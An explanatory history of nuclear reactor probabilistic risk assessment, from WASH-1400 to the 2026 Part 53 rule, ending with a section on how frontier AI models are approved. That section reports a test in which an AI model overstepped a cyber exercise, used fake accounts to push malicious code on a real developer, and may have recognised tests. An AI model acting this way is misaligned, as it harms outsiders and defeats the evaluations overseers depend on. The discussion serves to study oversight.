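The team put the possible error at a factor of 30 in either direction, which covers the whole range between the extremes. The same method would place the imaginary pumps between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, with a middle value of 1 in 1,000. That happens to be the figure we would get if a tenth of failures shared a cause. But the team adopted the middle value as a compromise "in the absence of more precise information," and had no measurements showing that real failures lay near it.

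The Reactor Safety Study also recalculated each system's chance of failure under a harsher assumption, that all the parts of one kind in a system, such as all its relays or all its pumps, could fail together. The results changed little, because the fault trees already contained many single faults that could disable a whole system, and a shared cause can at worst make several parts fail as if they were one. In most of the important accidents, one failed system was already enough to melt the core.

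This was a good reason not to worry much about shared causes within the accidents the team had listed, but it could not show that the list was complete. The team began with about 130,000 conceivable accident sequences across all their event trees and narrowed those for the pressurized-water plant to 78 that mattered. They wrote that if a "what if" about a fault inside the plant lay outside the event trees, "it is not a meaningful question and need not be considered further." But the trees would also have left out anything the analysts had not thought of, such as a surprise of the kind Harvey Brooks warned about in 1956.

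### Two plants and borrowed data

The AEC at first expected a project with a few employees and a budget of about $200,000, but Rasmussen's study took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. He worked on it part-time, while Saul Levine of the AEC ran it day to day at the agency's headquarters. About ten of the staff were AEC employees, and the others came from national laboratories, universities and companies such as Boeing, which supplied experts on fault trees.

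The Reactor Safety Study analyzed two plants in detail. Surry 1 was a pressurized-water reactor of 788 megawatts (electric), and Peach Bottom 2, in Pennsylvania, was a boiling-water reactor of 1,065 megawatts. Each was the largest of its type about to start operation. The team then applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980. They thought this would overstate the risk, because design work on both plants had started in 1966 and the AEC had tightened its requirements since then. But analyzing two plants could not show how much the risk varied among the other 98.

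Reactors had not run long enough to supply most of the failure rates needed, so the team borrowed figures for pumps, valves and other parts from coal plants, chemical works and other industries. For most of these rates, the highest plausible value was 10 or 100 times the lowest, and for a few it was 1,000 times. A computer picked a value at random from each range, calculated how often the system would fail, and repeated this many times to produce a range for the whole system's failure rate.

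The team argued that such rough data were good enough. An engineer comparing two pumps might need to know their failure rates to within a factor of three, but someone asking whether reactors were more dangerous than dams could tolerate an error of a factor of ten or more. That is reasonable if the final risk estimates are far apart and the stated ranges reflect the real uncertainty, but critics later attacked those ranges.

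### Small leaks, lost power and human error

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300. With 100 reactors running, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country each year. The August 1974 draft had estimated 1 in 17,000. Both estimates were far higher than the 1 in a million that people in the industry often quoted. Rasmussen's early prediction to the commissioners had therefore not kept his team from reaching an unwelcome result.

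The likely causes of a meltdown were also unexpected. The AEC's emergency cooling hearings had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but such breaks accounted for only about 5 percent of the estimated probability of a meltdown at Surry.

| What starts the accident at Surry | How often it starts | How often it melts the core |
|---|---|---|
| A hole more than 6 inches across | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 330,000 years |
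| A hole of 2 to 6 inches | Once in 3,300 years | Once in 170,000 years |
| A hole of ½ to 2 inches | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 50,000 years |
| Loss of outside electric power | Once in 5 years | Once in 170,000 years |

The smallest breaks mattered most because they were ten times as common as the largest, while the pumps needed to handle them were not much more reliable than those for large breaks. The table shows that a plant's ability to survive the largest break was a poor predictor of how often it would fail to survive a smaller one. The hearings may still have been useful, since large breaks might have ranked much higher at a plant without the emergency cooling the AEC required.

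A loss of outside power is one kind of transient, an event that forces a reactor to shut down. The team multiplied three estimates. Outside power failed about once in five years. The backup feedwater system then failed once in 6,700 times, and in one case out of five nobody restored the power within about an hour:

1/5 × 1/6,700 × 1/5 = about 1/170,000

WASH-1400 attributed nearly all of the estimated probability of a meltdown at Peach Bottom to transients. It estimated that the reactor would shut down about ten times a year, with about a 1 in 600,000 chance each time that every system for removing decay heat would fail. The chance that the reactor would fail to shut down when needed was about 1 in 800,000 each time. This estimate fell between General Electric's earlier one for the same kind of failure and the AEC staff's much higher one.

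Human error, testing and maintenance contributed substantially to the failure of about half the safety systems. In some circumstances an operator would forget to open a valve once in 100 times, while the valve itself would jam shut only once in 10,000. A pump that could not run during an hour of weekly maintenance was unavailable 1 hour in 168. After a large pipe break at Surry, operators would have to switch the emergency cooling by hand from fresh water to water collected from the containment floor, and their possible mistakes accounted for much of the chance that this step would fail.

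The team also found a fault that was easy to fix. Two valves in a row at Surry kept reactor water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, out of emergency piping built for 600. If one valve failed open, nobody would know, and if the other then ruptured, the high pressure would almost certainly burst the piping outside the containment. This would drain the reactor, disable part of the emergency cooling and let radioactive material bypass the containment. The team expected such an accident about once in 250,000 years, but it dominated the estimate for the plant's largest releases. Testing the valves every month would make the accident about 20 times rarer.

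### Why most meltdowns killed few people

The team confirmed that a melted core would eventually break through the containment, as the ACRS had feared, but found that the size of the release depended on how the containment failed. In about two-thirds of the estimated meltdowns at Surry, the fuel sank through the concrete floor while the rest of the building stayed intact and its sprays washed radioactive material out of the air. The soil then trapped most of what escaped. Peach Bottom had a smaller containment, which gas pressure was more likely to burst, so a meltdown there would usually release more.

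The team estimated the harm by combining the possible releases with weather records and census data in about 140,000 ways. They assumed officials would evacuate people downwind. They estimated that the most likely meltdown would kill less than one person on average and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The estimated chance of ten or more early deaths (those within about a year) was 1 in 3 million per reactor per year, so about one meltdown in 150 would be that deadly.

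The worst accident WASH-1400 reported would cause 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about 1 in a billion. WASH-740 had estimated almost the same number, 3,400, for a much smaller reactor, but without a defensible probability.

Early deaths alone give a very incomplete picture of the harm from a serious accident. For an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year, WASH-1400 estimated fewer than ten early deaths but 170 additional cancers a year, with most occurring over a few decades. If that rate lasted 30 years, the total would be about 5,000 cancers.

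### Reactors and meteors

Many more people read the study's 12-page executive summary than the rest of it. The summary's charts compared 100 reactors with other hazards. According to the summary, a hurricane would kill at least 1,000 people about once in 25 years, a fire once in 200 years and an airplane crash once in 2,000 years. An accident at one of the 100 reactors would do so once in a million years, as often as a meteorite. A person's chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

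Wellock traces these comparisons to Ramey, who had the study's plan expanded to include them. Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, had made a similar argument in 1969. He thought the public would accept nuclear power if experts measured its risks and benefits alongside those of other technologies.

Critics objected to the comparisons for two main reasons. First, the charts put well-measured risks, such as those of car and airplane accidents, beside nuclear estimates that depended on thousands of assumptions, and gave the nuclear probabilities an uncertainty of only a factor of five in either direction. Second, the charts of deaths included only early deaths. The summary explained that comparable figures for delayed deaths from other hazards did not exist, and it described the cancers a few pages later. But by leaving out delayed harm, the charts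 omitted much of what made a reactor accident different from a plane crash.

The summary stated that society, not the study's authors, should decide whether the risk was acceptable. The NRC's press release was less restrained. It described the risk as "very low" compared with other risks and quoted the agency's chairman calling the report "a soundly based and impressive work."

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the NRC's use of the study as proof of safety. It also criticized the study's treatment of quality assurance, the checks meant to catch faulty parts and poor workmanship. This mattered because Rasmussen's team had assumed, for most of the failure rates, that the equipment was properly designed. The team tested that assumption on a sample and found the earthquake design deficient in some areas, which they called "somewhat surprising."

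Fire raised a similar doubt. The team had judged that large electrical fires were unlikely to matter much. In March 1975, before they finished the study, a fire burned through cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team roughly estimated from this fire that fires might add about 20 percent to the chance of a meltdown. They considered this increase small enough to fall within their stated uncertainty, but warned that the estimate was based on one fire.

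### The Lewis panel

Representative Morris Udall, chair of a House committee that oversaw the NRC, wrote to the agency with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They included Frank von Hippel of Princeton University and Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the utilities. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method "sound" and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty.

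The reviewers found some errors that overstated the risk and others that understated it. The study team had repeatedly chosen pessimistic values out of regulatory habit, and had given operators no credit for improvising, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done during the fire. But the team had also treated common-cause failures inadequately and might have missed some accidents. The reviewers were unconvinced that earthquakes, fires and accidents started by human error added as little to the risk as the study claimed. They had no way to weigh the pessimistic errors against the optimistic ones.

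In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he believed Rasmussen agreed that the uncertainty was understated. The reviewers declined to say how wide the range should be. If, for example, the best estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right but the uncertainty was a factor of 30 in each direction, the real figure could be as low as 1 in 600,000 or as high as 1 in 670. At the higher rate, a group of 100 reactors would have a core melt about every seven years.

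EPRI's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's figures were probably pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. That would put the chance of a meltdown at no more than about 1 in 5,000. The Lewis panel, which included an EPRI scientist, had said it could not determine whether the figures were too high or too low overall.

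In a footnote, the panel recorded von Hippel's deeper doubt about whether the method could show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience. Rasmussen's team had pointed to almost 2,000 years of commercial and military reactor operation without an accident that affected the public, and inferred that the chance of one was less than 1 in 1,000 per year. Their estimate for a core melt was 20 times lower than that limit, and the difference depended on their trees and borrowed failure rates.

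Lewis and colleagues were harshest about how the team had presented and checked its work. They found the report "inscrutable" because a reader could hardly follow a calculation from beginning to end. They objected to "the invention and use of wrong statistical methods." Outside experts had sent about 90 letters on the 1974 draft, and the reviewers judged that the team had ignored or evaded some of the best criticisms. They also called the executive summary a poor description of the report. Lewis told the NRC that the summary read as a public statement that reactors were safe and should not have been attached to the study.

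### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress the agency's response on January 18. The NRC accepted the panel's findings and told its staff how they could use each part of the study:

| Part of the study | The NRC's position in January 1979 |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | Withdrew any past endorsement |
| Estimate of the overall risk | No longer regarded as reliable |
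| Review by outside experts | Inadequate, and to be improved in future work |
| Frequencies of particular accidents | Usable for comparing designs, but not as the main basis for a decision |
| Model of harm to the public | Not a basis for licensing a particular site until refined and tested |
| Event trees and fault trees | To be used more widely, where the data were good enough |

The NRC also ordered its staff to check whether past licensing decisions had relied too heavily on WASH-1400. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would now receive the Lewis report with it.

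The NRC had good reason to trust comparisons more than totals. If Rasmussen's team had assumed every pump was twice as reliable as it was, the total would be wrong, but accidents that depended on similar pumps would keep roughly the same order. The ranking could still be wrong. At Surry, the team estimated that the smallest leaks would cause about seven times as many meltdowns as the largest breaks, but the estimate for the largest breaks was uncertain by about a factor of ten. The ranking would also omit any accident the team had missed.

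The finding about the two valves was less sensitive to such errors. Engineers could see from the plant's design that one valve might fail unnoticed and that the resulting leak would bypass the containment. They could decide that a monthly test was worthwhile without knowing whether this would happen once in 250,000 years or once in 25,000.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later called WASH-1400 the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. Even critics who rejected the study's totals could learn from it which failures deserved attention. But in 1978 Lewis and colleagues found that the NRC was still giving too little weight to small leaks, transients and human error in its research and regulation. In January 1979 the NRC gave its staff until June 30 to write detailed procedures for using risk estimates.

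## What later risk studies found in plants licensed on margins, 1980–2026

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the NRC and the utilities began applying Rasmussen's method to individual plants. The AEC had already granted most of these plants permits or licenses based on conservative margins. The new studies let engineers check which dangers the margins had covered, which they had missed, and where the margins were larger than necessary.

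### One plant at a time

Zion and Indian Point came first because so many people lived near them. In the 1960s, the AEC's staff had used the two sites as an unwritten limit on how many people could live near a reactor. Commonwealth Edison finished its study of Zion in September 1981, and the owners of Indian Point finished theirs in 1982. Both studies examined earthquakes, fires and high winds in much more detail than WASH-1400 had, and found that these could matter as much as faults inside the plant.

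The NRC then studied five plants itself and published the results in December 1990 as NUREG-1150. Its analysts estimated the frequency of core damage, meaning overheating severe enough to ruin the fuel. The figures below are averages and exclude fires and earthquakes.

| Plant | Core damage about once in | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Gulf, Mississippi | 250,000 years | Loss of all AC power |
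| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | 220,000 years | Loss of all AC power |
| Surry, Virginia | 25,000 years | Loss of all AC power |
| Sequoyah, Tennessee | 18,000 years | Leaks of reactor coolant |
| Zion, Illinois | 3,000 years | Loss of cooling water to pumps |

Zion's figure improved to about once in 16,000 years after its owner changed the plant and its procedures. In the report's *Perspectives and Uses* section, the NRC warned against relying on estimates rarer than once in 100,000 years, because events that nobody had analyzed might be more likely. That warning applies to the two plants with the lowest estimates in the table. For every plant, the top of the likely range was 10 to 100 times the bottom.

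The analysts still needed expert opinion where they had no data, but they collected it more carefully than Brookhaven had in 1957. Seven panels of three to ten experts spent months on the hardest questions. Specialists first trained the experts to avoid overconfidence, using almanac questions with known answers, and later interviewed each one privately so they would not copy one another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that the resulting probabilities were still subjective, but each expert had written down a range and the reasons for it, so others could dispute both.

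### What the margins had missed

At three of the five plants, the main danger was a station blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside power and its emergency generators. The single-failure rule required backup power that could keep working after one fault, but designers did not have to assume that every source failed together.

At Surry, a blackout would stop all the electric pumps. A steam-driven pump could go on removing decay heat, but the operators would need instruments to run it, and the batteries powering those instruments would last about four hours. The crew would then have roughly three more hours to restore power before the water level fell below the top of the fuel. They might have less time, because the large pumps that circulate the reactor's water have seals that need constant cooling. Without power the seals could fail and leak, causing a loss-of-coolant accident,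 and the pumps that should replace the lost water would not run.

Zion had the same weakness even without a blackout. One cooling-water system served both the pump seals and the emergency pumps. It had spare pumps and valves, as the rules required, but all its water passed through one shared pipe. At Sequoyah, even a small leak would turn on the containment sprays, which drew on the same tank as the emergency cooling. The sprays would empty the tank quickly, which made the emergency cooling more likely to fail because the operators would have to switch to another source of water early, partly by hand and under stress.

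Analysts could find such links only by tracing what each system depended on. The AEC's reviewers had mostly checked systems separately, against an accident chosen in advance. At Surry, the accidents they had concentrated on turned out to be a small part of the total:

| Cause of core damage at Surry | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Station blackout | Once in 36,000 years |
| Pipe breaks and similar leaks | Once in 170,000 years |
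| Fire | Once in 90,000 years |
| Earthquake, using Livermore's hazard estimates | Once in 8,300 years |
| Earthquake, using EPRI's hazard estimates | Once in 40,000 years |

A fire in Surry's emergency switchgear room could burn the cables for both sources of seal cooling. No other equipment had to fail at random for the core to be damaged.

The two earthquake figures show how uncertain the totals were. The analysts used the same model of the plant for both, so the fivefold difference came entirely from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's and EPRI's differing estimates of how often strong shaking would occur. With Livermore's estimates, Surry's total was about once in 6,000 years, and earthquakes made up most of it.

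These findings do not mean that the margins had failed. Extra equipment could help in accidents its designers did not have in mind, as long as it did not share a hidden weakness with the equipment it backed up. After WASH-1400, Surry's owner connected several of the reactor's emergency systems to those of the reactor next door. Some of these connections were made to satisfy a fire rule, and together they made core damage about three times rarer. They were part of the reason that Surry's typical estimate for causes other than fires and earthquakes was about half what WASH-1400 had calculated.

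### Every plant examines itself

In November 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every operating plant to look for weaknesses in the plant. The owners sent in 75 studies covering 108 reactors. Camp, Dingman and colleagues reviewed them in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results* and traced the differences in core damage frequency to plant design, operating practice and the analysts' assumptions.

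Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists questioned those assumptions. The group pointed to Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri, which were built to the same design. Some events at Callaway were reportedly 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core than the same events at Wolf Creek. Differences in operation can explain part of such a gap. At Peach Bottom, for example, good maintenance had made the diesel generators about ten times as reliable as average. But a regulator who saw only each plant's total risk estimate could not tell whether the lower one reflected better operation or more optimistic assumptions.

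In 1991 the NRC asked for a second round of studies, covering earthquakes, fires, floods and storms. It summarized the 70 replies in 2002 in *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program*. Estimates of how often fire would damage the core ranged from once in 5,000 years to once in 25 million years. In about a quarter of the studies, fire was more likely to damage the core than all the causes in the first round combined. Rasmussen's team had estimated that fire would add about 20 percent to the chance of core damage.

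Plant owners listed about 240 improvements against fire, mostly changes to procedures and training. About 70 percent of plants proposed improvements against earthquakes, often just stronger anchors for equipment. Engineers found many of the problems behind these improvements by walking through the plants, which didn't require estimates of failure rates.

The earthquake studies also gave some support to the original margins. Once the owners had made their proposed repairs, every plant whose margin they measured could withstand at least the earthquake it had been designed for, and most could withstand a stronger one. The NRC reviewed the studies for reasonableness but did not check the calculations.

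### Where the margins were larger than needed

The clearest success was the containment. Surry's was designed for 45 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, and experts estimated that it would fail at about 126. In 1966 the ACRS had feared that a melted core would probably break out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that, for accidents starting inside the plant, Surry's building would hold in 81 percent of cases and fail early in about 1 percent. In another 12 percent, radioactive material would bypass the building through leaking valves or broken steam-generator tubes, which thicker concrete would not have prevented.

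The siting rule's assumed release was too severe in the timing and form of the iodine but greatly understated the cesium, which can contaminate land for decades. In 1962 the AEC's staff assumed that half of the core's iodine and 1 percent of its solids, including cesium, reached the containment at once. In 1995 the NRC estimated that in pressurized-water reactors about 40 percent of the iodine and 30 percent of the cesium would escape from the fuel over nearly two hours. Most of the iodine would travel as particles, which sprays can wash out of the air.

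A later NRC study of Surry and Peach Bottom found that the accidents it analyzed would cause "essentially zero immediate deaths," according to World Nuclear News' *Low risk from major accident consequences*. This can't be compared directly with the 3,400 deaths in WASH-740, because the newer study left out the rarest accidents and Brookhaven had deliberately looked for the worst one. Still, the slower and smaller releases in the newer study suggest that the early assumptions overstated the harm from most meltdowns.

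Some margins did harm. Designers had to assume that a large pipe broke just as outside power failed, so the emergency diesels had to start within about ten seconds. Operators tested them with repeated fast starts from cold, which wore out the engines and made a blackout, a more likely accident than the pipe break, harder to prevent. In 1984 the NRC moved to reduce those tests. At Surry, the estimated frequency of core damage would have been about a quarter lower if just one diesel had never failed to start.

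Other equipment did little. Until 2003 the NRC required many plants to have devices that slowly removed hydrogen after a pipe break. It dropped the requirement because a melting core would produce hydrogen far faster than the devices could handle, and an accident without melting would produce too little to matter.

The total cost of these margins is hard to calculate, but the output lost to one of them is fairly clear. Under the 1973 emergency cooling rule, applicants had to calculate as if the reactor were running at 102 percent of its licensed power, in case the instruments read low. In 2000 the NRC let owners with more accurate instruments use a smaller allowance and raise their output by the difference. For a 1,000-megawatt plant, a gain of 1.5 percent is 15 megawatts, about as much as a small wind farm. Larger costs are harder to attribute. The cost of an American containment building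 more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explain only part of the rise.

### A number for "safe enough"

The AEC had licensed reactors without defining "undue risk." In August 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, which came close to a definition. It wanted nuclear accidents to add no more than 0.1 percent to two risks that people near a plant already faced:

- **Early death.** About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents of all kinds each year. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the added risk should therefore stay below 5 in 10 million a year.
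- **Cancer.** About 2 in 1,000 died of cancer each year. For people within 10 miles, the added risk should stay below 2 in a million a year.

Suppose that a plant has a large, early release once in 100,000 years, and that it kills one in 30 of the people within a mile. Each person's risk is then:

1/100,000 × 1/30 = 1/3,000,000

This is below the limit of 1 in 2 million. The NRC later used two simpler benchmarks: core damage no more than once in 10,000 years and a large early release no more than once in 100,000 years.

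All five plants in NUREG-1150 met the two health goals comfortably, although the NRC did not include harm from earthquakes in that comparison. The goals also barely covered land contamination, so a plant could meet both and still have an accident that emptied a region, as long as most people left in time. The goals applied to the agency's rules as a whole, so a plant that met them still had to obey every existing regulation.

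Risk studies had already revealed one gap in the regulations, which the NRC filled with another deterministic requirement. In 1988 it required every plant to show that it could survive a station blackout for a fixed period, usually four or eight hours.

A policy statement of 1995 made this combination official. The NRC would use probabilistic risk assessment more widely, but to complement its deterministic rules and defense in depth. In 1998 it explained how in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers owners who want to change a licensed plant, for example by testing a pump less often. The guide limits how much the change may add to the yearly chance of core damage:

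| Added chance of core damage per year | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change, unless the plant's total risk looks unusually high |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times stricter. The owner must also comply with the regulations (or obtain an exemption), preserve defense in depth, keep sufficient safety margins and monitor the results. A change that adds almost nothing to the calculated risk can still fail these requirements if it leaves the plant dependent on a single barrier.

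The guide mostly relies on comparing two versions of the same plant, the kind of estimate the NRC had trusted most in 1979. But twenty changes that each add 1 in 2 million would together add 1 in 100,000, so the guide also tells reviewers to consider the cumulative effect.

There is not yet enough operating experience to confirm the estimated totals. American plants have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melting. By the reasoning that Rasmussen's critics used, that rules out rates above about one melt per 1,500 reactor-years with 95 percent confidence. The estimate for Surry is much lower, at one per 25,000 reactor-years, and the evidence for a rate that low still comes from analysis.

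### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami about 14 meters high then flooded its backup generators. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of less than 6 meters. Three reactors melted down, and explosions wrecked two of their buildings and that of a fourth reactor.

The accident was a station blackout, which American risk studies had ranked among the leading dangers for two decades. But those studies included little analysis of floods as a cause. None of the 70 American replies in the 1990s had reported a serious weakness to flooding or high winds, and about 80 percent had screened such hazards qualitatively, typically by checking the plant against the NRC's 1975 review plan and walking around the site. In effect, the old margins determined which hazards the new method left out. Most studies also covered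 one reactor at a time, so they could not show how one flood might disable several.

Some people think that fuller use of risk assessment in Japan could have prevented the Fukushima disaster. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous essay on Wellock's history of the subject, reports that Wellock is sympathetic to this view but doubts it, because the earthquake was larger than experts had thought possible on that fault. The essay adds that TEPCO had considered and rejected a sea wall high enough for such a tsunami. If so, the company had already considered the danger, and an estimate of its probability would have helped only if managers had been willing to act on it.

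Radiation killed nobody quickly at Fukushima, which fits the later studies of releases. But more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

The NRC responded in 2012 by ordering American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the fuel during a blackout, whatever its cause. This was the oldest form of defense in depth, protection that did not depend on predicting the accident. In 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to drop a proposed requirement that plants protect this equipment against newly recalculated floods and earthquakes. The majority preferred to decide plant by plant whether the new estimates justified more protection.

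### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the cost. The order directed the agency to rewrite its regulations and decide on new reactors within 18 months. It also cut the ACRS to the minimum the law required, which dates back to Senator Anderson's reforms of 1957, and directed it to concentrate on novel questions.

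The order also told the NRC to reconsider two foundations of radiation protection. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The other is the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which in effect adds a margin below the legal limit. Critics say ALARA makes companies spend money avoiding doses whose effects are too small to measure, though such doses could still cause some harm, particularly when many people receive them.

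Part 53, a rule that Congress had asked for in 2019, was the first large change to take effect, on April 29, 2026. It lets a designer use risk analysis to set many of the safety requirements for a new reactor, whether water, gas or molten salt cools it. The NRC finished the rule more than a year before its deadline, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Applicants can still use the older, more prescriptive rules instead, as Morgan Lewis notes in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

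The NRC (2026) says that Part 53 will make licensing faster and cheaper while keeping safety first. According to Nuclear Engineering International (2026), its officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and the cost of an application to fall by as much as half. Supporters also argue, with good reason, that rules about pipe breaks and emergency water make little sense for a reactor that contains no water. Without Part 53, designers would need an exemption from each of these rules. Many of the proposed reactors are small, so they hold less radioactive material.

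The final rule also left out a requirement related to ALARA. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell 2026) quotes the NRC's explanation that its general radiation rules already covered the subject. In July the NRC proposed loosening its criteria for reactor sites.

Guerra and Khlaaf, safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry, object that the government is discarding tested principles without a well-researched replacement. They also argue that the order reduces the NRC's independence and that AI companies' demand for electricity adds to the pressure for speed.

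The record since 1980 gives each side some support. Regulators removed the hydrogen devices and relaxed the diesel tests after studying how particular plants worked, and they had good evidence that little safety would be lost. But Part 53 is meant largely for designs that have hardly run. Analysts studying those designs will have to borrow failure rates from other machines, as Rasmussen's team did, and may not know which systems share a hidden weakness. Analysts found such weaknesses at Zion and Surry when those plants were already running.

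Prototypes could supply some of the missing evidence. *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* (Hogan Lovells, 2026) describes a companion proposal that would let applicants rely on designs that the Departments of Energy and War had already authorized and tested. This resembles the trial run that the most cautious members of the ACRS wanted before anyone built the Detroit breeder. But the NRC would be relying partly on the judgment of the Department of Energy, which also promotes nuclear power and so has the same conflict of duties that the AEC had. By December 2026, no reactor licensed under Part 53 had an operating record against which to check that judgment.

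## How advanced AI models are approved today without a mature science of alignment

In the United States and the European Union, the developer of an advanced AI model decides whether to release it, usually under a safety policy that it wrote itself. No outside body has to approve the release. Twelve companies published such policies after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

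The policies cover frontier models, a loose term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers can count operations easily, but the total is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

A developer has to decide whether to keep training a model, whether to let its own employees use it, and whether to release it and with which safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

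### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In a capability evaluation, testers find out what a model can do, such as break into a computer network or give useful help with a weapon. They often switch off its safeguards first to find out the most it could do. Alignment is mainly about propensity, which is what a model tends to do without being asked. A model might be able to break into a company's computers but never try to, so capability and propensity need separate evidence.

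A model's capabilities are easier to test than its propensities, or what it tends to do. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions might have helped or the model might have held back. To measure a propensity, testers have to observe how the model behaves in a sample of situations and hope that the sample resembles the situations it will encounter in use.

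The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, discovered a propensity by accident while testing a capability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left the internet connected, as they usually did then, and the model ran without its normal cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

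Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models detected the test.

The number of runs matters too. If a newer model completed all 43 without overstepping, its record would prove little, like the accident-free years of the early reactors, because it would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only overstepping rates above about 1 in 15. A model that overstepped once in 1,000 tasks would pass the test 96 percent of the time, and would overstep about 1,000 times in a million tasks.

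Testers can lower that limit by running more tests, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If it can recognize a test, even a million tests without a failure would be poor evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which can reveal a plan to cheat. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this reasoning does not always match a model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to lie in their chain of thought.

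### Anthropic's stricter safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed dangerous capabilities and set a threshold for each. A model needed stricter safeguards if it reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet shown that it was far enough below one.

The company applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant capability was helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company released the model with the stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, without having determined whether it needed them. It had ruled out the need for the level above. Anthropic released a sister model, Claude Sonnet 4, under Level 2.

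The new safeguards against misuse relied on classifiers, separate AI programs that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer one dangerous question after another. It did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up.

It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without safeguards. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If the weights filled 2 terabytes and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to copy them, and security staff might notice before the copy finished.

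This was a conservative margin much like those in reactor licensing, since Anthropic required more protection than it could show was necessary. It also let staff improve the safeguards before anyone was sure they mattered. But Anthropic alone decided to add them, and said it might remove them if later tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. The classifiers also dealt only with dangerous requests from people and did not protect against a model that misbehaved on its own.

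Such a safeguard may also not always be working. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap led the company to revise its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Earlier versions committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, urged the company to reverse version 3.0's "walk-back on pause commitments" and to replace verbal thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. Anthropic replies that its commitment to safety has not changed and that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to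 Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic now publishes periodic reports on how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2. Its argument about misalignment runs roughly as follows:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they have hidden from testers.
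2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should cause little harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere and that Anthropic has missed.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations should also cause little harm.
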